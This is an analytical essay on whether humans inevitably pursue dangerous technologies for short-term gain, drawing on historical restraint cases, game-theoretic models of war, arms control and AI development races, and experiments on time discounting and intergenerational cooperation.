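# Are humans predictably short-termist about war and profit? The evidence from restraint in dangerous technologies

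## The claim and how history could test it

Technological inevitability is the view that people will build whatever is useful and within their reach. One common argument for it is that humans by nature take immediate gains, in war and in business, so somebody will build any technology that offers power or money, whatever harm it does later. Writers have applied this argument to nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and in the last few years to artificial intelligence (AI), where they use it to conclude that trying to slow development is futile.

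The argument makes factual predictions, and there is plenty of history to test them against. States have armed and disarmed, companies have sold and withheld dangerous products, and scientists have continued and abandoned hazardous research. But the people who come closest to making the argument mean different things by it, so a case that refutes one version may not refute another.

### Who has made the claim

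In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and was by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave three reasons why banning dangerous technologies would fail. The first was that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate for long (technologies with both kinds of use are now called dual-use). He wrote that officials had managed to keep secret military science separate from open science for perhaps half a decade. The second was that cheats would benefit from this closeness, so a ban would have to hold worldwide, and an authority able to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their quarrels. The third, which he thought most important, was cultural. Prohibition went against "the whole ethos of the industrial age", and people might accept it only after the disasters they feared had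 happened. He concluded that "the counsel of restraint is unlikely to be heeded". Of future powers such as control of the climate, he wrote that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited".

None of the three reasons depends on impatience. A government that cared as much about 2055 as about 1955 would still have struggled to tell harmless research from harmful research and worried about cheating.

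J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, gave a more personal version in April 1954, at the hearing that led to the loss of his security clearance: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that the argument about what to do with it comes afterwards. He was describing the pleasure of solving a problem, which is neither profit nor military advantage. The remark is also less sweeping in context, because he was explaining a change of mood about the hydrogen bomb. His advisory committee had opposed a crash programme in 1949, when no good design existed, and he doubted that its report would have had the same tone if its members had known about the design that emerged in 1951.

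The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful formulation of the claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His "technological completion conjecture" is that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. His reason is that, as instruments and general understanding improve, even a technology that nobody funded becomes so simple to develop that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom did not insist that the conjecture is strictly true. A capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed.

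The conjecture is a weaker argument against restraint than it looks. It sets no date for obtaining a capability, and, as Bostrom notes, obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. The conjecture is therefore compatible with a ban that lasts fifty years, or with a weapon that is built but never used.

Recent statements about AI are looser. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", but he also called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, and asked for limited regulation. Elon Musk, whose companies also build AI, was blunter in a July 2026 interview with the editor of *The Economist*, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026): "But even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." Moments earlier he had said that if there were a stop button,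 people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone. Being unable to stop AI and not wanting to stop it are separate positions. Someone who builds a technology because he expects it to bring abundance may be badly wrong about the future, but he is not neglecting it. Musk also thought something could be done. In the same interview, Fortune reported, he proposed regular safety calls between the leading AI companies.

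### The case that restraint is possible

The best-known plea for restraint is a *Wired* magazine article by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) feared technologies that copy themselves, whether engineered organisms, molecular machines or robots. He thought defences would come too late or do as much damage as the technologies themselves. The only alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

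Joy doubted human prudence. He noted that work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany's surrender had removed its original purpose, and he attributed this to momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. But he liked one precedent, the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. By his account, the government saw that these weapons would take enormous effort to create and that hostile states or terrorists could then easily copy them. He thought the hard part of repeating this restraint would be verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one, and companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary markets.

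In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better course. Another rebuttal, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called worldwide relinquishment "obviously unrealistic". One precedent was admittedly weak support for such a large policy.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, offered many more. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Part of this is trivial, since most possible machines are useless and nobody wants them. Grace thinks the trivial part still matters. If a certain kind of AI would probably destroy its makers, it belongs with the useless machines, and someone might build it by mistake but would have no economic incentive to do so.

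The more substantial part is a list of technologies that Grace guesses are valuable and that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. It includes medical research, nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. Human genetic modification is probably the strongest example, because many countries have held back from it without any explicit agreement, although Grace supposes it would make them more competitive. She adds that economic pressure is often weak even where nobody objects. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

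The values in the list are guesses, as Grace says. Fracking and nuclear power are large industries, so people have at most slowed them. She writes of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that "maybe these just aren't useful", in which case giving them up took no self-denial. The list does show that people often delay technologies out of caution, which counts against the view that slowing a technology would be unheard of. Whether it also counts against von Neumann's or Bostrom's claims depends on details that a list can't provide.

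### Four claims that travel together

A single well-documented exception refutes the claim that people always take the short-term gain, so hardly anyone would defend it under questioning. The claim worth testing is that people nearly always take it. Refuting that requires knowing how often people declined a dangerous gain, as a share of all the occasions when they could have taken one. Those occasions are hard to count because projects that people turned down early leave few traces and historians forget them.

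A different claim is that people undervalue the future. The usual tool here is the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A future payoff's value today is its amount multiplied by δ once for each period of delay, or by δᵗ for a delay of t periods. Suppose a company can sell a hazardous product now and earn 100, or spend ten years making it safe and then earn 150. The company waits if its yearly δ is 0.97, because the later 150 is then worth about 111 today, but sells now if δ is 0.90, because the 150 is then worth only about 52.

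Short-termism is choosing a smaller gain now over a larger one later because the later one gets too little weight. Taking the smaller gain does not by itself prove short-termism, because the right choice depends on what the money could earn in the meantime. Suppose a company can sell now for 100 or wait ten years and sell for 150. If it could safely invest the 100 at 3% a year, it would have about 134 after ten years, so selling now would be a short-termist mistake. If it could earn 10%, it would have about 259, and selling now would be the better choice.

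The same company might also sell early for reasons that have nothing to do with its patience:

- The harm falls on others. Say the safe version would earn only 90, while the early version does 200 worth of damage to people living nearby. A perfectly patient company (δ = 1) still sells early, since the damage never enters its accounts. Economists call such a cost, or a benefit that falls on outsiders in the same way, an externality.
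- A rival is in the market. Two companies would each earn 150 by waiting. If only one sells early it earns 180 and the other nothing, and if both do, each earns 60. Selling early pays better whatever the rival does, and the pair end up with 60 each instead of 150. This is a collective-action problem: each actor gains by doing what leaves all of them worse off.
- The managers are mistaken. They believe the safe version would earn 80 when in fact it would earn 150. They care about the future as much as anyone and have misjudged it.

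An observer who sees only a dangerous product on the shelves cannot tell which of these happened. The remedies also differ, because making the company pay for damage does not correct a false belief, and a company about to lose the market to a rival still faces that pressure when it has good information.

Refuting the claim that people undervalue the future would require choices in which the same person receives both payoffs, knows what they are and has no rival. In those choices, people would have to wait about as readily as a sensible interest rate and the risk of non-payment would justify. Confirming the claim would not show that people disregard catastrophes, because a large enough stake can outweigh moderate impatience. The company with a δ of 0.90, for example, would still wait ten years for anything above about 287 rather than take 100 now.

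The claim closest to von Neumann's, and to much of what people now say about AI, is that competition forces even patient actors to go ahead with a dangerous technology. In Quartz's summary, Amodei's essay argues that the prize is so great that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. The evidence against this claim would be actors who had capable rivals, could not bind them, and held back anyway. Restraint by a monopolist or under an enforced treaty does not test it. Whether rivalry compels anything also depends on the payoffs. Grace observes that if building the technology destroys everyone, a rival's decision to build gives no reason to join in. With a middling chance of destruction, each side in her simple model does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can hold as well as mutual racing. The formal theory of arming and war covers how patience and rivalry interact over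 repeated rounds.

The remaining claim is that observers can predict the outcome. It is easy to overlook because it is implicit in the word "inevitable". Even if people are short-sighted and pressed by rivals, outsiders might still be unable to predict which technologies will appear, when, or who will have them. Testing this claim means comparing forecasts written beforehand, rather than explanations written afterwards, with what happened and with what a simple extrapolation would have predicted.

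Von Neumann only partly supports the claim. He declared that people will exploit new powers, but in the same essay he wrote that experience shows the social effects of technical change are not predictable in advance and that most first guesses are wrong. Some of his own guesses were wrong too. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that intervention in the climate would probably come at about the same time, on a scale hard to imagine. Bostrom's reply to such failures is that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. Nobody may know where a traveller will be after one hour, even though everyone knows where she will be after five. Technology may be similar, but people deciding whether to attempt a ban mostly need to know what will happen in the near term.

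### What counts as restraint

A case counts as restraint only if the technology was feasible, the actor stood to gain from it, and concern about harm helped to stop it. Each condition excludes examples that would otherwise bias the test toward one side. The self-replicating molecular machines that Joy feared fail the first condition because nobody has shown how to build them, so their absence is not evidence of restraint. Useless machines fail the second because nobody stood to gain from them. The eleven years that penicillin lay idle fail the third because no one was holding it back out of fear.

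The closest published work to this test is AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which is narrower. It collects cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of "concerns about downsides that wouldn’t directly affect that actor". This definition excludes actors who hold back for their own later safety, as the United States did with biological weapons by Joy's account, though such cases bear most directly on short-termism. Both kinds of case belong in the record, but it helps to note whose future was at stake because they count against different claims.

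In this test, "stood to gain" has to refer to what the actor believed at the time, because people who have given something up tend to say afterwards that it was never worth having. Budgets, military plans and rivals' purchases from before the decision are better evidence than memoirs. It also matters how much of the benefit would have gone to the actor who decided, which economists call value capture. Few technologies stop for a single reason, so "helped to stop it" should mean that the actor would have gone noticeably further if everyone had thought the technology harmless.

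Restraint can also begin at different stages. It can begin at research, as when early recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium, or temporary halt. It can also begin later, at building, sale, deployment or use. Nuclear weapons passed every stage, and states have made thousands of them, yet no one has exploded one in war since August 1945. People who think such technologies are inevitable can fairly cite the stockpiles, and their opponents can cite the eight decades without wartime use. Early restraint is generally stronger evidence against the claim that whatever is useful gets built, while restraint in use shows only that those who have a technology may not use it.

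The other scale is how long restraint lasts. Von Neumann accepted that a delay of a few years might be valuable for a military secret, but he thought a ban on a technology would have to last. Grace thinks it is a bad mental habit to treat a temporary halt as no halt at all. Whether a delay is long enough depends largely on its purpose. Five years may be plenty of time to write safety rules, but useless against a weapon that is just as tempting in the sixth year. Where restraint is still in force, we know only its minimum length, because a ban that has held for thirty years could end tomorrow or last much longer.

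## Why patient states still arm and fight, in theory

Game theorists have built models of patient governments, ones that do not undervalue the future, and in many of these models the governments both arm and fight. A war or an arms race is therefore not enough to prove that real governments are impatient, though they may be.

### Repeated rounds and slow detection

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the earlier case of two companies tempted to sell a hazardous product early. Two states each choose whether to arm. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of R = 3, and if both arm, each gets P = 1. If only one arms, it gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, both arm.

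Playing repeatedly gives each state something to lose. Suppose they agree to hold back, and each threatens to arm for ever once it discovers that the other has cheated. A state that keeps the agreement gets R in every round. A state that cheats gets T for as long as the other fails to notice, say k rounds, and P in every round after that. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

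With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If cheating comes to light after one round, any state with a δ of 0.5 or more will keep the agreement. If detection takes five rounds, δ has to be at least about 0.87. A state with a δ of 0.8 would therefore keep an agreement that its rival can check every round but, with the same patience, break one that takes five rounds to check.

A larger gain from cheating has a similar effect. If arming alone yielded 20 instead of 5, perhaps because the weapon was decisive, the threshold would be about 0.89 if cheating were detected after one round and 0.98 if it were detected after five.

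Even where patience makes cooperation possible, it doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to arm in every round, neither gains by holding back alone, however much it cares about the future. In some situations, repeated interaction doesn't help at all. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagined two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can't protect them, because the victim would be dead. A weapon that could disarm a rival in a single blow would put states in much the same position.

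### Why rational states fight at all

War is harder to explain than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, because states can negotiate. Fearon began by noting that war destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence it produced.

His example has two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This is the bargaining range, and it exists because fighting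 is costly. Even if each state expected to gain from fighting, we still need to explain why they missed a settlement that both would have preferred.

One reason is private information. If both states in the example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80 and no division of $100 could satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a motive to exaggerate its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan could hardly correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's boasts, and revealing its plans would have made it harder for Japan to win.

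The other main reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself to keep it. Fearon also considered prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that this is also a commitment problem. The rivals could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting, if they could make the loser accept the result.

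Powell thought that scholars had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength, yet they often keep fighting. In 1939 Britain went to war as it grew more confident about Hitler's aims, because it had decided that it would not accept them.

### When patience leads to war

A commitment problem can make a patient state more warlike than an impatient one. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 per period forever. State A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but its rival is growing stronger, and from the next period on that probability will be only 0.3. The winner keeps the whole prize from then on. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.3, once.

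If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7/(1 − δ) − 0.3. If A waits, the rival will offer concessions to prevent an attack, but this period it can give up at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. Next period the rival will be strong and will concede only what A could get by fighting then, which is 0.3/(1 − δ) − 0.3. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[0.3/(1 − δ) − 0.3].

At a δ of 0.5, attacking is worth 1.10 and waiting 1.15, so A waits. At a δ of 0.9, attacking is worth 6.7 and waiting 3.43, so A attacks. A switches to attacking at a δ of about 0.53. One period of the prize is half the value of the whole future to the impatient state but only a tenth of it to the patient one, so the same bribe does much less to deter a patient state from attacking.

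The war is still wasteful. At a δ of 0.9, a promise to give A 0.68 of the prize in every period would be worth 6.8 to A and leave 3.2 for the rival. War now would give A 6.7 and the rival 3 minus its own costs. Both would gain from the promise, but A knows that the rival will want to offer less once it is strong. In Fearon's general version, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later and c is the declining state's cost of war. He stressed that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and need not fear an invasion.

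How much patience matters depends on whether war does one-time or lasting damage. A one-time loss of 0.3 is trivial to a state that cares about the distant future. Powell also analyzed a version in which war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize and the declining state makes the offers. In that version, a very patient state attacks only if the shift in its chance of winning, Δ, satisfies Δ(1 − d) > d. With the example's shift of 0.4, it attacks only if war would destroy less than about 29% of the prize. Enough lasting destruction can thus deter even a patient state that expects to lose ground.

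Powell showed more generally that bargaining breaks down when power would shift, within one period, by more than the two sides save by not fighting. He showed that the same mechanism applies to first-strike advantages, since a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. It also applies to disputes over strategic territory, where a concession makes the next demand harder to resist.

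He described a separate route to war that also depends on taking the long view. A state may be able to deter its enemy for ever, but the total cost of doing so over all future years may be greater than the cost of a war that might remove the threat. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wrote that the government would then have to consider whether "our duty to future generations" required it to start a war at the best moment. Eisenhower did not start such a war.

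### Why arms control needs the right kind of monitoring

Arming raises the same puzzle as war, since two states could save money by agreeing in advance on whatever military balance an arms race would produce. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), point out that arming is in one way more puzzling than war, because it happens almost everywhere. The obvious explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete without a reason why states so often refuse the inspections that could dispel that fear.

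Their main model has one state that may arm and another that monitors it. In each period:

1. The monitoring state either takes some costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers a division of whatever the two dispute.
2. The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it can secretly invest in arms. This costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once and gives it a stronger bargaining position.
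4. If the investment fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ. This probability is higher when the other state is open to monitoring.

Without a deal, the state that can arm stays closed and does so. Its opponent either tolerates this or responds at a cost. In a deal, the first state refrains from arming in return for better offers, which end if it gets caught. The authors show that a deal without inspections is possible if and only if

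δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

S is the total value the deal saves, so it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than without a deal. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is the reward at risk, multiplied by the chance that the monitoring state learns of the cheating, either because it succeeds or because the state detects a failed attempt.

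For example, suppose δ is 0.9 and, in each period, arming costs 0.1 and has a one-in-ten chance of success. Suppose also that the other side would tolerate the arming without a deal, so a deal would save only the programme's expected cost, about 0.53. If the weapons would be worth 3 to the state that acquires them, the deal holds when each failed attempt has at least a 29% chance of being detected. If they would be worth 4, that chance must be at least about 50%.

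Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement. It is stricter for technologies that a state can develop quickly, that would shift power a great deal, or that look like civilian ones. Warships are therefore easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar military effect.

Inspections can always meet the transparency requirement, but they may reveal more than cheating. An inspector looking for banned weapons on a military base also learns how to attack the base. If monitoring exposes too much, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. The other state expects this and refuses to open up. The security requirement is that openness stay below the level at which this happens. A deal with inspections exists only if some level of openness would expose cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable.

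The model yields three predictions:

- If a state's own intelligence is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat, there will be a deal without inspections.
- If it isn't, but inspections can make up the difference safely, there will be a deal with inspections.
- If the necessary inspections would reveal too much, there will be no deal.

In the model, states would always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat. Both sides discount the future, but the obstacle to a deal is that neither can credibly promise not to misuse an advantage.

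### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the predictions against three sets of negotiations, using government papers, memoirs and histories to judge what officials believed about monitoring at the time.

The first was the dispute over Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States couldn't confirm the suspension by itself. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work, and inspectors learned of some of it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. To be convincing, inspections would have to include Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons and protecting him. But the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the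 CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

This explains well why Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had so little to hide. Coe and Vaynman go further and say that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That is less certain, because it assumes that Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was satisfied about the weapons. By their own account, Washington was trying to remove him throughout the period.

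The negotiations between the world wars allow a cleaner comparison, because the same governments discussed several kinds of weapon at about the same time. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the number, size and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. They had no inspections and didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one soon. By contrast, conscription let countries expand an army quickly, and aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production.

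Inspections could have verified limits on land and air forces, as the Allies' supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown. Britain refused them because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want anyone to know, least of all France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack. American officials worried that Japan might learn about the defences of the Philippines. So the powers reached no agreement on these forces.

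A rival explanation is that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little support for this in the conference records or in internal British and American discussions. Governments never agreed on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the ones it relied on as defensive. Coe and Vaynman also mention an option their model leaves out, a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. This would have slowed the build-up of mechanised forces and made cheating easier to spot, but the cost to the civilian economy would presumably have been enormous. With a dual-use technology, a rule that is easy to verify may give up most of the benefits.

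Coe and Vaynman compared failed Cold War negotiations with later successes. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of bombers and missiles, with extensive inspections, and the talks failed. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I, produced an agreement without inspections. Satellites had improved by then, and they could count silos and submarines more reliably than missiles, so negotiators limited the launchers. This fits the theory, but better satellites weren't the only change. Coe and Vaynman note in their appendix that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

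Satellites were less useful for monitoring the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections either. Some called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. Verification was also difficult because one Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the similar SS-25, which it would allow. American engineers designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two apart by the dimensions of the second stage, without anyone opening the canister.

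Soviet views of inspection changed as well. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. They had decided that inspections would embarrass the military without affecting the balance of power.

The INF case shows that better monitoring can rescue a deal, but it is weaker evidence that monitoring mattered most. The theory depends on how risky leaders think inspections are, and the Soviet assessment changed under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had other reasons to want agreements too. A government that wants a deal may also find it easier to conclude that inspections are safe.

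Using a dataset on national military capabilities, Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. The rivals would have kept large forces even with successful deals, so the figure doesn't measure how much arming was caused by fear of inspections or how much spending deals would have saved. Coe and Vaynman infer that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial share of failures to control arms. But spending is a poor measure of how common the trade-off is, because a few rich rivals account for so much of the total. The three settings were chosen for their variety, so they show that the problem arises in very different places, but not how often.

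### Races that cut safety

States and companies also race to develop technologies that could harm whoever builds them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They had AI in mind, but they say the model also applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the teams don't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

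A team that cuts safety is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero at full safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

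| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and so does a higher μ, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, doubling μ to 2 cuts the risk from 50% to zero. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

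The teams in this model take risks because they dislike losing to each other, not because they are impatient. Each team makes one choice and values the outcome in full, so the model has no discount factor. The most alarming figures depend on an enmity of 1, at which a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams with an enmity of 0 take full precautions.

Monitoring makes restraint possible in the arms control models, but information is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because of what the players can do with it. Their teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't make agreements or respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. They continually choose how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead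 of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firm in front slows down out of self-interest. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, so the same risks can lead to either. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival finds out. Greater patience favours restraint, because patient firms put more weight on the future profits that a disaster would destroy. Patience has the opposite effect on a declining state facing a stronger rival, because the state then puts more weight on the years it would spend under worse terms.

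In a laboratory version of such a race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern.

### What the models leave open

A model can show that patient actors might fight, arm or cut safety under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. None of these studies measured any government's discount factor, and the same arms race is consistent with many values of δ, depending on how quickly each side can detect cheating and how much it would gain by cheating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) rightly separates the incentive to race into parts due to discounting, to harm that falls on others and to the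 contest itself, but the size of each part depends on the numbers that go into the model.

The payoffs are often assumptions too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race to build AI with broadly human-level abilities is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it carries such large risks and makes rivals so much more likely to race. If that is right, countries that race anyway are making a mistake, and they can't justify it as the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

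Most of the models also treat a state as a single person, which leaves out one of the more plausible sources of short-termism. Fearon deliberately set aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm, though he thought them very important in practice. Powell sketched a case in which the faction in power starts a war that is bad for the country, because winning would improve the faction's own chances of staying in office. Its members need not undervalue the future, since they care about their own share of it rather than the country's. But a leader who expects to lose office next year may behave exactly like one who doesn't care what happens after that.

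## Experiments on patience, future generations and forbidden weapons

Experimenters can separate motives that are usually mixed in historical records. They can pay the same person sooner or later, make strangers bear the cost, or let one player's greed ruin the whole group, and then compare the results. But the conditions are artificial, since players risk a few euros or nothing, and hardly any of them have run a government or a company.

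### Money now or more money later

The broadest recent test of patience covered 61 countries, home to about three-quarters of the world's population. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people to choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum in a year.

Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 in a year and, if they refused that, $750. Those who chose to wait were offered smaller sums for waiting, $510 and then $505. In other countries the starting sum was about a tenth of the average monthly household income. The researchers also asked about gains ten times as large, and about payments the participants would have to make.

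Each refusal of a larger, later payment sets an upper limit on a person's yearly discount factor, δ. Someone who prefers $500 now to $550 in a year is behaving as if δ were below 0.91. Refusing $600 implies a δ below 0.83, and refusing $750 implies a δ below 0.67. At a δ of 0.67, a profit ten years away is worth today less than 2% of its amount.

Ruggeri and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0, for people who always made the patient choice, to 19, for people who never did. The average was 10.3. National averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, so every country showed some impatience. But differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variation in scores. The rest was between people in the same country, so although humans are impatient on average, the average is a poor guide to how patient any particular person is.

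Taking the money now isn't always a mistake, and Ruggeri and colleagues argue that it is rational in a bad enough financial environment. Prices in Argentina were rising by about 50% a year, so the local equivalent of $750 a year later would have bought about as much as $500 did at the time. People in countries with very high inflation had a much stronger preference for immediate gains, while people with low incomes for their country were no more impatient than others there.

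More than half of the participants (54%) were inconsistent in at least one way that economists had already described, and some of these inconsistencies matter for restraint. The most common, at 40%, was to discount gains more than losses. Such a person would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. If people think of the harm from a technology as a future loss to themselves, their impatience about profit may poorly predict what they would do about the harm.

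Present bias, by contrast, can undermine restraint. Someone with this bias prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one year. Such a person could sincerely agree to a moratorium that begins next year and then want to cancel it when it is due to start.

The choices were hypothetical, although Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that people choose similarly when the money is real. The bigger limitation is that the choices involved rewards the chooser would certainly collect within two years, not a catastrophe that might happen to someone else in thirty.

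### Leaving something for the next group

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Intergenerational Goods Game, in which restraint benefits only other people. Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each may take between 0 and 20. If they take 50 or fewer units in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five players. If they take more, the pool does not refill and every later generation earns nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance that another will follow.

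Hauser and colleagues call this chance δ and use it to represent how much the present generation values the future. It differs from a person's own patience because the players never collect anything from later generations. A selfish player does best by taking 20 whether δ is 0.1 or 1. A pool that every generation sustains yields 250 units on average over its life, while a first generation that takes everything gets 100 and leaves nothing. The game therefore tests whether people will benefit themselves by leaving their successors worse off, and it provides little evidence about whether they undervalue their own future.

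When players chose freely, 68% took a fair share of 10 units or fewer. Even so, most pools ran out at once. Of 20 pools, 18 went on to a second generation, and only 4 of those were still full. Two lasted to the third generation and none to the fourth.

In one real group, for example, the members took 10, 20, 10, 10 and 5 units. Four stayed within their fair share, one of them well under it, but the total came to 55 and the pool was lost. The player who took 20 gained 10 units by doing so. If this group and all its successors had stayed within the limit, later generations could have expected 200 units in total.

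In another version, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median (middle) vote. If the votes were 5, 10, 10, 10 and 20, for example, each player received 10, the total was 50 and the pool refilled. With this rule, all 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

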